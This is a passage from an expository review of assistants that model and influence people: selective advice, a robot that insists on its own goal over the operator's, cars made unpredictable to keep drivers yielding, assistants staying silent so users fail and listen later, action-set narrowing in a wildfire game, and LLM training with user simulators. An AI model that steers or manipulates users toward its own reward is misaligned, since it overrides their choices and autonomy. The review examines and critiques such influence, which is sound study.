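The effect differed significantly between confident and less confident people, although the fall among the less confident could be due to chance. Among the confident, silence seems to have prevented a decline in acceptance more than it raised acceptance. When their first answer was wrong, their acceptance fell from 56.7% to 41.4% under constant advice, while under selective advice it was 60.6% before the first silence and 67.2% afterwards.

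This resembles the update rule, but participants never learned whether they had been right, so they could not tell useful advice from redundant advice, which the rule requires them to do. Their opinion of their own skill predicted how they responded to silence, but their actual accuracy did not. If engagement drifts towards $1-c$, then $c$ may have to be the accuracy people believe they have. A confident person who is often wrong would then tune out as quickly as an expert.

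Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the result to the effort of weighing each recommendation, which confident people rated lower when advice was selective. But they estimate that this accounts for only about 2.3 points of the 15-percentage-point difference in acceptance. The experiment also withheld advice at random, so it shows that silence can keep some people listening, but does not test whether a planner can choose the right moments to stay silent.

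### A robot that insists or gives way

People also change their plans to fit an assistant's. *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues, 2017) studies an operator who uses a joystick to direct a robot arm towards one of two bottles on a table. The robot has information that the other bottle is the better choice, perhaps because the operator's bottle is too heavy or because the robot's estimate of that bottle's position is less certain.

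The operator's *adaptability* $\alpha$ is the probability that they switch to the robot's goal after seeing the robot pursue it, rather than keeping their own. Adaptability differs from the adherence level because a switch lasts. An operator who has adopted the robot's goal continues to steer towards it, whereas someone who follows one recommendation may ignore the next.

Only the robot's movements affect the bottles, so a robot rewarded only for the task would ignore the joystick. Nikolaidis and colleagues therefore add a penalty for each step on which the robot appears to pursue a different goal from the operator's. In their experiment, the reward was 11 for the better bottle and 10 for the other, and the penalty was 0.32 per step.

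An operator with adaptability $\alpha$ takes $1/\alpha$ steps to switch on average, so by these numbers insisting loses about $0.32/\alpha$ and gains 1. As a rough rule, insisting is worthwhile if $\alpha$ is above about 0.32, ignoring discounting and the possibility of giving way later. Since $\alpha$ is unknown at the start, the robot has to learn it by moving towards its own bottle and watching the joystick. If the operator keeps pushing the other way, low values of $\alpha$ become more likely and the robot complies.

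Fifty-one people each cleared the table three times with one of three versions of the robot. The first version always went for the better bottle, the second always helped with the participant's choice, and the third estimated how adaptable the participant was. With the third version, 9 of 16 participants ended up guiding the robot to the bottle they had not originally wanted, and 12 did so at least once. Only 2 of 17 changed goals with the second version. The third version therefore earned significantly more than the second, though less than the first.

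Participants rated their trust in the adaptive robot at 3.94 out of 5, significantly higher than for the robot that always insisted. Trust in the adaptive and compliant robots did not differ detectably, but the groups of 16 or 17 people may have been too small to detect a moderate difference.

### Influence that fades

Three trials are too few to show whether people keep adapting. In *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues, 2025), people shared a simulated road with an autonomous car 36 times. The car was programmed to try to slow them down, for example by merging in front of them, and its model of their reactions never changed. At first they often yielded, but by the end the 45 online participants chose to pass the car significantly more often, and the 10 people who drove in person got further along the road.

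A system can keep its influence over people by being hard to predict. Drivers who know that a car will give way, for example, have no reason to yield. *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues, 2026) tested three controllers on 30 drivers, who met each controller in 20 merges. The predictable controller had a median trust rating of 5 out of 7, but drivers increasingly took advantage of it. The unpredictable one kept them yielding but had a trust rating of 2. The third switched between the two styles and made drivers yield about as much as the unpredictable one, with a trust rating of 3. The operators in Nikolaidis and colleagues' study might also have learned to outlast the robot if they had worked with it for weeks.

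### Helping or steering?

Sagheb and colleagues define influence as robot behaviour that changes what the person does and increases the robot's reward, whether or not the person benefits. In their driving study, the car earned reward for slowing people down, while participants earned points for moving forward. An exercise assistant can use similar mathematics to serve the patient's goal, so we cannot tell from the method alone whether the influence is legitimate.

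Nofshin and colleagues would allow their interventions only for people who already have a long-term goal, and the assistant must not change that goal. This rules out the worst cases, but it doesn't protect someone whose goal matters less to them than the assistant thinks. The patient with $\gamma = 0.5$ who values recovery at 10 and a patient with $\gamma = 0.8$ who values it at 4 both have the goal of recovering, and both work only when at most two sessions remain. An assistant that saw only their unaided choices couldn't tell them apart. Raising the first patient's discount factor helps them get something they want very much, but raising the second patient's to 0.95 would make them work with three sessions to go, for a result that isn't worth the effort by their own standards.

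The assistant could ask people whether they want the intervention. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, distinguish permissible preference change from manipulation, and stress that people also have preferences about how their preferences should change. A patient who wishes they were less impatient has a reason to welcome the intervention, unlike one who has thought about it and would rather spend their evenings differently. But someone who asks for encouragement on Monday may want to be left alone on Friday. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) notes that philosophers still debate what counts as a person's welfare when their preferences change, and which changes are legitimate.

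In the robot study, the designers set how much the operator's wishes counted by choosing the 0.32 penalty. With no penalty, the robot would ignore the operator completely. Even with the penalty, simulated operators who never adapted sometimes ended up at the robot's bottle, because the robot was already close to it by the time it inferred that they would not adapt. Operators' right to refuse is worth less if they have to resist for several steps before it takes effect.

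The trust ratings also do not show that the steering was justified. The bottles stood symmetrically on the table, and the experimenters designated whichever bottle the participant had not chosen as the better one. Participants who switched gave up their choice for an advantage that existed only in the robot's reward function, yet the group still reported high trust in the robot. This result would be reassuring if the robot were right about which bottle was better, as when the operator is about to pick up a bottle with an unstable grip. But a robot that was wrong could have used the same method and might have kept the same trust.

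An assistant can also steer people by staying silent. Under Steyvers and Mayer's rule, a mistake made without advice raises engagement, so an assistant could in principle let someone fail so that they listen later. In the default setting this would not be worthwhile. When a fully engaged person faces an unfamiliar situation, silence leads to 0.7 fewer correct decisions on average and preserves only 0.09 of engagement. Silence could be worthwhile if current mistakes did little harm and later ones did a great deal, but the person might reasonably object to being left to fail for this purpose. Wolczynski and colleagues consider it a baseline requirement to explain the advising policy to users, who could then at least decide whether they want such an assistant.

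Letting users decide when to get help avoids much of this difficulty. *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI* (2026) points out that help on request preserves autonomy but requires people to interrupt their work and recognise that they need help. The confident person who is wrong may not realise they need it, and the short-sighted patient may not want help when it would work. Letting that patient request help in advance, and easily withdraw the request, would respect both their wish to recover and their right to stop.

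## Narrowing the choices in a wildfire game

Designers don't need a model of how people respond if they can test many versions of an assistant on enough people and keep the one that works best. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) tuned an assistant this way for a game about fighting wildfires. At every step, the assistant removes the actions that an AI agent rates poorly, and the person must choose from the rest without a recommendation. This is similar to Hand and Brain chess, where one player, the brain, limits their partner to one type of piece.

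### The game and the agent

The player sees a forest of 10 by 10 tiles, some of them on fire, and puts out one burning tile per step. The other burning tiles can ignite healthy neighbours, and each burns out after three steps. A healthy tile has between one and nine trees, and each burning neighbour ignites it with a probability of 0.1 times its number of trees. A tile with five trees and two burning neighbours therefore catches fire with probability $1-0.5^2$, or 75%. The reward for a step is minus the number of tiles that caught fire, and the game ends when nothing is burning.

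The agent is a neural network trained without human participants on 150,000 simulated games. For each burning tile, it estimates $Q^*$, which assumes optimal play afterwards.

### How the set is built

In each state, the system rescales the agent's scores so that the best tile gets 1 and the worst gets 0. It then draws a random number $W \ge 0$ and offers the player the best tile, plus every other tile whose rescaled score $\tilde q$ satisfies

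$$\tilde q(s,a) + W \ge 1-\varepsilon$$

Suppose the agent expects to lose 20 more tiles after putting out tile A, 21 after B, 24 after C and 30 after D. The rescaled scores are 1, 0.9, 0.6 and 0. Ignoring $W$, the player can choose only A at $\varepsilon = 0.05$, A or B at 0.2, and A, B or C at 0.5. At $\varepsilon = 0$ the player only carries out the agent's decisions, and at $\varepsilon = 1$ the player can choose any tile and gets no help from the agent.

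Because of the rescaling, if only two tiles are burning, the lower-rated one gets 0 even if the agent rates them almost equally, so the player loses that option unless $\varepsilon$ is close to 1. How much the player can give up for a given $\varepsilon$ also depends on the gap between the best and worst options. In the example, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ lets the player give up one tile, but it would let them give up three if the worst option were 30 tiles worse than the best.

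### Why the noise helps

Without $W$, tile B would appear suddenly when $\varepsilon$ reached 0.1, and the average result could jump at that point. Games played at $\varepsilon = 0.09$ would then be a poor guide to results at $\varepsilon = 0.11$.

$W$ is the absolute value of a normally distributed number with standard deviation $\sigma = 0.01$. With this noise, B is available about 5% of the time at $\varepsilon = 0.08$, 32% at 0.09, 62% at 0.095 and always from 0.1. Straitouri and colleagues prove that if $\varepsilon$ changes to $\varepsilon'$, the changes in the probabilities of all possible sets add up to at most

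$$\frac{2\sqrt{2}}{\sigma\sqrt{\pi}}\,|\varepsilon-\varepsilon'|$$

however many actions there are. Players respond to the set they see and not to $\varepsilon$ itself, so their average total reward cannot jump either. It changes by at most $L\,|\varepsilon-\varepsilon'|$ for some constant $L$. The proof needs no assumption about how well people choose.

The proven value of $L$ is too large to be useful in practice, though. With the game's discount factor of 0.99, it exceeds 1.5 million, while a player can lose at most 100 tiles. Straitouri and colleagues used $L = 150$ in their experiments instead.

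### Finding the best setting

Choosing $\varepsilon$ is a *bandit problem*, like that of a gambler who must find the best of several slot machines by playing them. Each value of $\varepsilon$ is like a machine, and each whole game by a human player is like one pull of its lever.

The algorithm begins with the intervals from 0 to 0.5 and from 0.5 to 1. It has people play a few games at the midpoint of each and compares the average rewards. It discards any interval that is too far behind the best one, cuts the remaining intervals in half, and repeats the process with more games per interval. In round $k$ the intervals have length $2^{-k}$, and an interval survives if its average is within

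$$\Big(2+\frac{L}{2}\Big)\,2^{-k}$$

of the best. With $L = 150$, this margin is 38.5 in the first round, 9.6 in the third and 2.4 in the fifth. The number of games per interval quadruples each time, from 4 to 16 to 64 and so on, so the algorithm spends most of its games on the settings that still look good.

A theorem limits how far the chosen setting can fall short of the best one, but this limit can fail with some probability. For the values used in the experiment, the formula for that probability gives more than 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing there.

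The practical evidence is better. People played 400 games at each of about 40 values of $\varepsilon$, and Straitouri and colleagues then ran the algorithm on the recorded results. For the same number of games, the algorithm came closer to the best setting than a method that divided the games evenly among 100 intervals. One run used 30,000 results, nearly twice as many as people had produced, so it must have reused many of them. The study cost £5,280, or 33 pence per game, so a live run of 30,000 games would cost about £9,900.

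### Sixteen thousand games

Straitouri and colleagues recruited 1,600 people through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. Each person played ten games with a mix of settings, and the top 10% of scorers earned double pay.

Results were best with $\varepsilon$ around 0.08 to 0.12, where the average reward was 29.65% higher than for people playing alone and 2.31% higher than for the agent alone. The reward counts losses, so for every 100 tiles lost by unaided players, the agent lost about 72 and players with the system lost about 70. The agent alone therefore achieved about 94% of the improvement.

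The curve starts near the agent's result at $\varepsilon = 0$, rises slightly to a peak around 0.1, and ends far lower at $\varepsilon = 1$. Several settings beat the agent, so the improvement is less likely to be a fluke. But Straitouri and colleagues picked the best range after seeing the results, which tends to exaggerate its lead, and the t-test they report ($p = 0.01$) does not correct for this. Testing $\varepsilon = 0.1$ on a new batch of games would avoid this bias.

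### What a weaker player can add

In the general version of the method, the person may know things the agent does not, as a doctor does after talking to a patient. Such knowledge is an unlikely explanation here, because the agent also received the state of the game.

More likely, people and the agent make different mistakes. Suppose that half of all decisions are close calls, where the agent can barely tell the tiles apart. The agent picks the better tile in 55% of the close calls and 95% of the other decisions, so it is right 75% of the time overall. A person is right 60% of the time in both. If the person decides the close calls and the agent decides the rest, together they are right 77.5% of the time. To improve on the agent's results, the person only has to be better than the agent at the close calls.

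The study does not show which choices improved the results. If people were correcting flaws in the network's estimates, a better-trained agent could make their contribution unnecessary, though a doctor's knowledge of a patient would be harder to replace.

### How unusual the result is

A person and an AI system show *complementarity* when they do better together than either does alone. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) defines it as a yes-or-no property, so a 2% lead counts the same as a 30% lead.

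Combinations of people and AI uncommonly outperform both, even by a small margin. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, analysed 106 experiments and found that combinations did worse on average than the better of the two alone. According to MIT Sloan, where Malone works, combinations have better prospects on tasks where people outperform the AI. In the wildfire game, the combination did better than either alone even though the agent far outperformed people.

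The restriction may be part of the reason. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (2026) argues that a single AI model cannot be best both at earning people's trust by agreeing with them and at helping where their judgement is weak. The wildfire system needs less trust because players cannot reject the restriction.

People who are free to ignore advice can also achieve complementarity. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people managed stock with suggestions from a language model that was given the output of a standard ordering algorithm. They scored 10.2% higher than the better of two alternatives, in which either the language model or a person decided with only the algorithm's help.

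Milani Fard and Pineau (2014), in *Non-Deterministic Policies in Markovian Decision Processes*, had already tried offering sets of actions as hints. Players had ten clicks to visit as many Wikipedia pages containing a target word as they could. A program highlighted promising words, but players could click on any word. The table gives the average number of pages found.

| Target word | Program alone | People alone | People with hints |
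|---|---|---|---|
| Marriage | 1.88 | 1.94 | 2.63 |
| Military | 4.72 | 4.86 | 5.61 |
| Book | 3.77 | 3.67 | 4.39 |
| Animal | 2.50 | 3.18 | 3.42 |

The hints helped significantly for the first three words, where the program was about as good as people, but not for "animal", where it was clearly worse. (Milani Fard and Pineau used seven words but collected enough data for only four.)

Their sets also protect against a series of poor choices. They value each action as if the person will always make the worst choice the later sets allow:

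$$Q^{\Pi}(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a) \min_{a' \in \Pi(s')} Q^{\Pi}(s',a')$$

Here $\Pi(s')$ is the set offered in state $s'$. The sets must keep this worst case within a chosen percentage of $V^*$. The wildfire system checks each step separately, so ten choices that each give up one tile can lose ten tiles in total. Tuning $\varepsilon$ accounts for these losses on average but does not limit them in any one game.

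### Taking options away

Some evidence supports making the restriction binding. In *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) had 2,751 people label pictures from a shortlist. People alone were right 76.0% of the time, and the classifier used to make the shortlists was right 84.8% of the time. At every competitive setting, participants did better when they had to choose from the list than when they could also pick something else.

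But the labels were ordinary categories such as animals and vehicles, and participants had no private knowledge that could justify choosing outside the shortlist. A fire commander who knows that people are trapped beside a low-rated tile would need to send a crew there, and a binding shortlist could prevent it. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) studies how a shortlist can make someone fail at a single decision they would have got right alone, and finds a trade-off between limiting such cases and raising average accuracy. In the wildfire study, players with the system were more likely to reach any given reward than either unaided players or the agent. Some may still have done worse in games they would have played well alone, but comparing groups of games cannot reveal such cases.

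### Measuring instead of modelling

The method's great advantage is that real people play every game to the end with the assistant in place, so the average reward includes their later mistakes and their reactions to losing options, without any estimate of $\pi_H$ or $V^H$. In the chess simulations, by contrast, an inaccurate clone of human play could make the advice based on it look good. Straitouri and colleagues did use simulated players, based on a pilot with 30 volunteers, to choose $\sigma$ and a promising range for $\varepsilon$. An inaccurate simulation could have led them to test the wrong settings, but it could not have inflated the results.

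However, the measurements yield only one value of $\varepsilon$, which applies to every player and every state. An expert might do better with more freedom than a beginner, but nobody will play thousands of games to find their own value. Designers could tune $\varepsilon$ for groups of similar skill, though this would take more games. Participants also switched between settings, so the experiment does not show how people would play after months with the same one.

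Tuning also cannot change how the agent ranks the actions. In the two-move example, A gets a rescaled score of 1 and B gets 0, so every set contains A and the assistant can never offer B alone. This is harmless if the assistant stays for the next move, because it can remove the wrong follow-ups and make A worth 1 to any player. If it leaves after the first move, a player with $p = 0.5$ does best at $\varepsilon = 1$, where choosing evenly between A and B, as they usually do, earns 0.6. An assistant that used $Q^H$ would recommend B, which earns 0.7.

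$Q^H$ would be wrong in the wildfire game too, because it assumes that the player continues without help. The correct value of an action assumes that the player will keep choosing from narrowed sets:

$$Q^{\varepsilon}(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a) \sum_{C} \Pr(C \mid s',\varepsilon) \sum_{a' \in C} \pi(a' \mid s',C)\, Q^{\varepsilon}(s',a')$$

where $C$ is a possible set and $\pi(a' \mid s',C)$ is the probability that the player picks $a'$ from it. At $\varepsilon = 1$ this is $Q^H$. Near $\varepsilon = 0$ it is close to the value of the agent's own play, and for a good agent that is close to $Q^*$. The best setting was near 0.1, so the agent's assumption about later moves was probably not far wrong, which may be why its ranking worked.

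To test whether modelling the person helps, researchers could randomly assign players to sets ranked by the agent's scores or by estimates of $Q^{\varepsilon}$. They would tune $\varepsilon$ separately for each ranking and compare the two on new players. Ranking by $Q^{\varepsilon}$ would have to beat both ranking by the agent's scores and the agent alone. If it won only by offering smaller sets, the gain could come from tighter control rather than from knowing the player better. The comparison should also count the games needed to train the human model, since the simpler method could use those games for tuning. The experiment would need many games, because detecting a lead half as large as the 2.31% lead with the same confidence takes about four times as many.

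A method based on $Q^H$ itself is most likely to beat the agent's ranking when the assistant can narrow only one or two decisions per game and the player makes the rest alone. If it did no better even then, the human model would not be worth building for this game.

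## Language models trained on what users do next

The wildfire assistant had a single setting to tune, and tuning it took thousands of games. A language model has billions of adjustable numbers, and training it to look ahead requires finding out how a conversation would continue after each of many possible replies. People can't continue every conversation several times, so developers usually train with a *user simulator*, a program that plays the user and is typically another language model.

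Conversation is a sequential decision problem too. The state is the conversation so far, the assistant's action is its next reply, and the user's response determines much of what happens afterwards. But developers often train assistants on ratings of single replies, which favours replies that look best at the time. A complete answer based on a wrong guess tends to look more helpful than a question, even when the question would lead to a better result.

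### Ask or guess?

Suppose an assistant receives a vague request, and its best guess at what the user wants is right one time in four. If the guess is wrong, the user notices with probability $n$ and gets it corrected, which takes effort worth 0.2. Guessing is therefore worth

$$0.25 + 0.75 \times 0.8\,n = 0.25 + 0.6\,n$$

Alternatively, the assistant can ask a question first, which takes effort worth 0.1. With probability $a$ the user knows the answer, and the result is then right. Otherwise the assistant has to guess as before. Asking is better if

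$$a\,(0.75 - 0.6\,n) > 0.1$$

$a$ must be above 0.22 for a user who notices half of all wrong results, and above 0.67 for one who notices all of them. Someone who can't describe the report they want but will recognise a bad one may be better off with a draft. The assistant should ask a question when the user knows exactly what they want but rarely checks the result.

### A reward for the whole conversation

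Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *COLLABLLM*, trained a model to take later turns into account. Let $h$ be the conversation up to the user's latest message, $m$ a possible reply, $g$ the user's goal and $f$ the turns that follow. The *multiturn-aware reward* of the reply is

$$\mathrm{MR}(m \mid h,g) = \mathbb{E}_{f \sim P(f \mid h,m)}\big[R^*(h,m,f \mid g)\big]$$

where $R^*$ scores the conversation as a whole. This is a Q-value. Its continuation contains the assistant's own later replies as well as the user's, so it is closer to the value of a move in Stochastic Tag Team than to $Q^H$. A question has a high value only if the user can answer it and the assistant can then use the answer.

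To estimate this average, the training program adds the reply to the conversation and has the simulator and an assistant model continue from there. The simulator was GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, instructed to pursue a given goal, match the style of the earlier messages and behave like a typical user. Each continuation stops after a few turns to save computation.

The score of a conversation $t$ has three parts:

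$$R^*(t \mid g) \approx S(t,g) - \min\big(\lambda N(t),\,1\big) + J(t)$$

$S$ measures success at the task, such as whether the final answer to a mathematics problem is correct. $N$ counts the tokens (words or fragments of words) the user reads and writes, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for each. $J$ is another language model's rating, from 0 to 1, of how engaging the conversation was. Counting tokens is a crude measure of effort, because a short question can take more thought than a long paragraph.

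Wu and colleagues started from Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. They trained some versions to imitate the replies with the highest reward and others to prefer the better reply in each pair. They then continued training with new simulated conversations in which the model took part.

### Results in simulation

The tasks were editing a document towards a target article, writing code, and solving hard mathematics problems. The simulated user knew the goal but did not state it fully at the start. The table compares the untrained model, the same model instructed to ask questions, and the version trained on pairs from new conversations.

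| Task and measure | Untrained | Instructed to ask | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents, similarity to the target (BLEU) | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Code, pass rate | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Mathematics, accuracy | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |

Wu and colleagues report an average gain of 18.5% over the better baseline, with absolute gains of 1.8 to 4 points. They also report 46.3% more "interactivity", but a language model rated this quality, and the training reward included a similar rating. The study also used the same simulator for training and testing, a weakness it shares with the chess simulations.

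On the document task, Wu and colleagues found that models did better when trained on rewards that included one to three future turns than on rewards for the next reply alone. This held for all three next-reply rewards they tested, including one that combined task success with effort and engagement. Looking two turns ahead gave a good balance between better results and extra computation.

In one example, a user asked for a function that splits a text file into words. The untrained model wrote one that also converted the text to lower case and removed common words, which the user didn't want, and the program was still wrong after a correction. The trained model first asked about the details and then wrote a program that passed every test. A judge that rated only the first reply scored the untrained model's code higher. A reward for immediate task success gave both replies zero, since one was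 wrong and the other contained no solution. Only the rewards that accounted for later turns were clearly higher for the trained model's question.

The trained model also asked questions when it didn't need to. On a separate set of questions about short texts, it asked for clarification in 52.8% of the ambiguous cases, compared with 16.3% for the untrained model, but also in 27.7% of the clear cases, compared with 9.6%.

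### Results with people

Wu and colleagues then had 201 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk write a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement with one of the three assistants. Participants were 17.6% more satisfied with the trained model. People using it spent 10.4% less time than those with the untrained model and 15.6% less than those with the model instructed to ask questions, which it often repeated. Of the people with the trained model, 56.9% rated their document very good, compared with 39.3% of those with the untrained model.

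Answering questions takes time, so the time saved is good evidence that the questions were useful. However, participants rated their own documents, so the study can't show whether other readers would prefer them. It also can't show how many people would have given up when the assistant replied with a question, because participants had to continue for at least eight turns.

### Anticipating the user's reply

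A model can learn from the multiturn-aware reward without predicting what the user will say. Shekkizhar, Cosentino and Earle (2026), in *Beyond the Assistant Turn*, tested whether models can make such predictions by having 11 of them write the user's next message. In one family, larger models were more accurate on school mathematics, with scores rising from about 41% to 96.8%, but the share of messages that reacted sensibly to the answer stayed near zero when the models wrote their most likely text. With more random sampling, the share rose to 22% for one model. Training a small model with the CollabLLM method also raised it, although this method doesn't train a model to write users' messages. The test is indirect, because a model that writes poor user messages may still give replies that suit users.

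Zeng, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Theory of Mind*, trained this prediction directly and used it to improve replies. "Theory of mind" is the psychological term for understanding what others know, want and intend. At each turn, their assistant can ask a question, write a draft, or submit the last draft that the user saw. If it chooses to write a draft, it does the following:

1. It writes the draft without showing it.
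2. It predicts what the user would say about it.
3. A fixed set of rules looks for phrases in the prediction that suggest dissatisfaction, such as "wrong" or "could you".
4. If the rules find one, the assistant revises the draft and predicts again, up to three times. Otherwise it shows the draft to the user.

During training, a simulated user supplies the correct answer to each prediction. It replies to the draft that the assistant shows, and afterwards the program also collects its replies to the hidden drafts. The model learns from the sum of two losses:

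$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{GRPO}} + \eta\,\lambda_{\text{pred}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}$$

The prediction loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}$ is large when the model gives the user's actual reply a low probability. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{GRPO}}$ comes from group-relative policy optimisation, which runs several conversations for the same task and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The factor $\eta$ keeps the prediction loss from dominating.

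The score of each conversation is its task result minus an effort penalty of at most 0.01. An assistant with this objective would put the user through a much longer conversation to improve the task result by slightly more than 0.01. In CollabLLM's reward, by contrast, the penalty can cancel out complete success at the task.

| Method | Mathematics | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted model | 69.1 | 34.0 | 13.7 |
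| Trained on the conversation's score | 74.1 | 48.9 | 17.9 |
| Hidden drafts, no training in prediction | 77.8 | 47.0 | 18.0 |
| Hidden drafts, trained in prediction | 79.6 | 51.1 | 19.1 |

The figures are the percentage of problems solved, the percentage of tests passed, and a measure of overlap with a target document. The coding scores have a standard error of about 3 points, so the difference in coding, taken by itself, could be due to chance. But training in prediction improved the results in all three tasks, with and without the penalty for effort. It also reduced the number of replies users had to write by 8% in coding and 17% in writing.

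Those savings are relative to the same method without prediction training. The two simpler baselines stopped after their first program or document, so their users had less to do and got worse results.

### Comparing the two methods

Zeng and colleagues used coding and writing tasks from CollabLLM but did not test their method against it. The two studies used different models, simulators and measures, so the published scores don't show which method is better. On coding, the untrained models scored 34% in one study and 9.3% in the other. The baseline that learned from the conversation's score has the same goal as CollabLLM but, unlike CollabLLM, never used the user's feedback in coding and writing. Beating that baseline is therefore weak evidence that a method would beat CollabLLM.

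CollabLLM learned to ask more questions, while the model that anticipates replies stopped asking them in mathematics, rarely asked them in coding (2.9% of its decisions) and asked them often only in writing (32.7%). When Zeng and colleagues added a bonus that kept questions frequent, results got worse in all three tasks. They explain that a mathematics problem is already complete and a coding request leaves few details open, whereas a writing request leaves out most of what the user wants.

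The simulated user may be another reason. In the mathematics task, it responded to 95.6% of wrong answers with wording that the rules classed as dissatisfied. In the earlier example, $n$ would then be close to 1, which makes drafts attractive because the user catches nearly every mistake. People who need help with competition problems would miss many more mistakes. Zeng and colleagues did not test real users and call such a study the most important next step.

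### Handing the code back

An assistant can also avoid guessing the goal by doing only the predictable part of the work. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applied this idea to programs that suggest code while someone types. Such a program has to decide where to end each suggestion. A long suggestion saves typing if it is right, but it often makes a choice that the programmer wanted to make differently.

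Their method, Empower, learns where to stop from finished programs. It cuts each program at a random point and uses an untrained language model $\hat\pi$ to estimate how likely the next $i$ tokens were, given everything before the cut. It then trains the assistant to write the longest continuation whose total probability is above a threshold:

$$\hat\pi(\ell_{n+1:n+i} \mid \ell_{1:n}) > 2^{-\eta}$$

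Here $\ell_{1:n}$ is the code before the cut. Suppose the next five tokens have probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.95 and 0.6. The joint probability is 0.89 for the first four tokens and 0.54 for all five. With $\eta = 0.32$, the threshold is 0.80, so the assistant learns to write four tokens and leave the fifth to the programmer. Training doesn't require anyone to rate suggestions or state a goal.

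The name comes from *empowerment*, a measure of how much influence someone's actions have on what happens later. Ellis and colleagues use a version that measures how much the programmer's next token reveals about the future text:

$$I(\ell^H_{n+1};\,\ell^+ \mid \ell_{1:n}) \;\le\; H(\ell^H_{n+1} \mid \ell_{1:n})$$

The left side is the mutual information between the next token and the later text, in bits. The right side is the entropy of the next token, which measures how hard it is to predict. A choice between two equally likely tokens has an entropy of 1 bit, while a token that is 99% certain, with one alternative, has 0.08 bits. Someone typing predictable code therefore has little influence on the later text at that moment. If the assistant types it for them, they get to the next real decision sooner.

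The inequality implies that predictable text always has little influence, but unpredictable text may have little influence too. The method therefore identifies code that is safe to take over more reliably than it identifies important decisions.

### A programmer who can't delete

Ellis and colleagues first tested the method with language models acting as the programmer. The table shows Pass@1, the percentage of 554 contest problems for which the first finished program passed every test, alongside the best result from any other assistant.

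| Assistant model | Gemma as programmer: Empower | Best alternative | Llama as programmer: Empower | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.6% | 7.0% | 28.2% | 17.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.8% | 10.1% | 21.8% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 17.0% | 10.1% | 24.9% | 17.4% |

Empower did better in every comparison, though one lead was only about the size of the standard error. Ellis and colleagues report an average gain of 192% over a fine-tuned baseline, but their detailed results show gains close to that only for the Llama assistant.

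The setting favoured a cautious assistant. The simulated programmer could accept or reject a suggestion and add up to ten tokens, but could never change earlier code. Accepting one wrong suggestion could therefore ruin the program, whereas a real programmer would delete it. The comparison also leaves out a programmer working alone, so it doesn't show whether any of the assistants was better than no help.

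Eighteen people then tried Empower and an untrained assistant that wrote at most 20 tokens at a time. Neither they nor the researchers knew which was which. Fourteen (78%) said they would enjoy using Empower more ($p = 0.015$). They accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, compared with 6.2% for the other assistant, and later deleted less of the code they had accepted. Eleven found its suggestions more relevant, but that result could easily be due to chance.

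Empower also made fewer suggestions, about 208 per person compared with 333. By these averages, people accepted around 17 suggestions from Empower and 21 from the other assistant, so much of its appeal may have come from interrupting less. Participants had already spent up to 25 minutes on the same problem without help, so they probably knew what they wanted to write and had less use than usual for long suggestions. Ellis and colleagues do not report whether either assistant helped people solve more problems.

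The study also used a much looser threshold than the simulations. Pilot participants tended to prefer $\eta = 4$, which allows continuations with a total probability as low as about 6%, compared with 80% in the simulations. The best stopping point for a simulated programmer may therefore be a poor guide to what people like.

### Influence is not success

A programmer who chooses an unusual variable name strongly influences the later text, because the name will appear many times, but the program works equally well with any name. This example illustrates a general objection to empowerment, which is that being able to change more things does not necessarily make someone better able to get what they want.

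*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves that an assistant that maximises empowerment can choose badly for this reason. Suppose it can give someone either a machine with two buttons, for tea and coffee, or a dial that sets a lamp to any of 1,024 colours. The dial provides 10 bits of influence and the buttons provide 1, so the assistant would choose the dial, even for someone who only ever wants a drink.

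Inferring goals more accurately from outcomes doesn't solve the problem either. If someone rewires the machine so that each button delivers the other drink, an observer who knows this can still tell from the drink delivered which one the person wanted, but the person always gets the wrong drink.

In work on human power, researchers have replied to this objection by counting the goals a person could reach. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, proposed such a measure, and Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derived a similar one from a list of desirable properties:

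$$I_h(s) = \log_2 \sum_{g} C_h(s,g)^{\zeta}$$

$C_h(s,g)$ is the probability that person $h$ would reach goal $g$ from state $s$ if they tried, with a discount for delay. The exponent $\zeta$, with a suggested value of 2, gives more weight to goals that the person can reach reliably. With the working buttons, a person who wants either tea or coffee has 1 bit of power. With the lamp or the rewired buttons, they can reach neither goal.

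The original definition of empowerment assumes that people use their actions as well as possible, while this measure uses a model of how they really act. The two differ in the same way as $V^*$ and $V^H$, but they cover every goal a person might have instead of one known reward.

It affects how many options an assistant should offer. Suppose a person choosing from a menu of $k$ options picks the one they want with probability

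$$\frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{\beta}+k-1}$$

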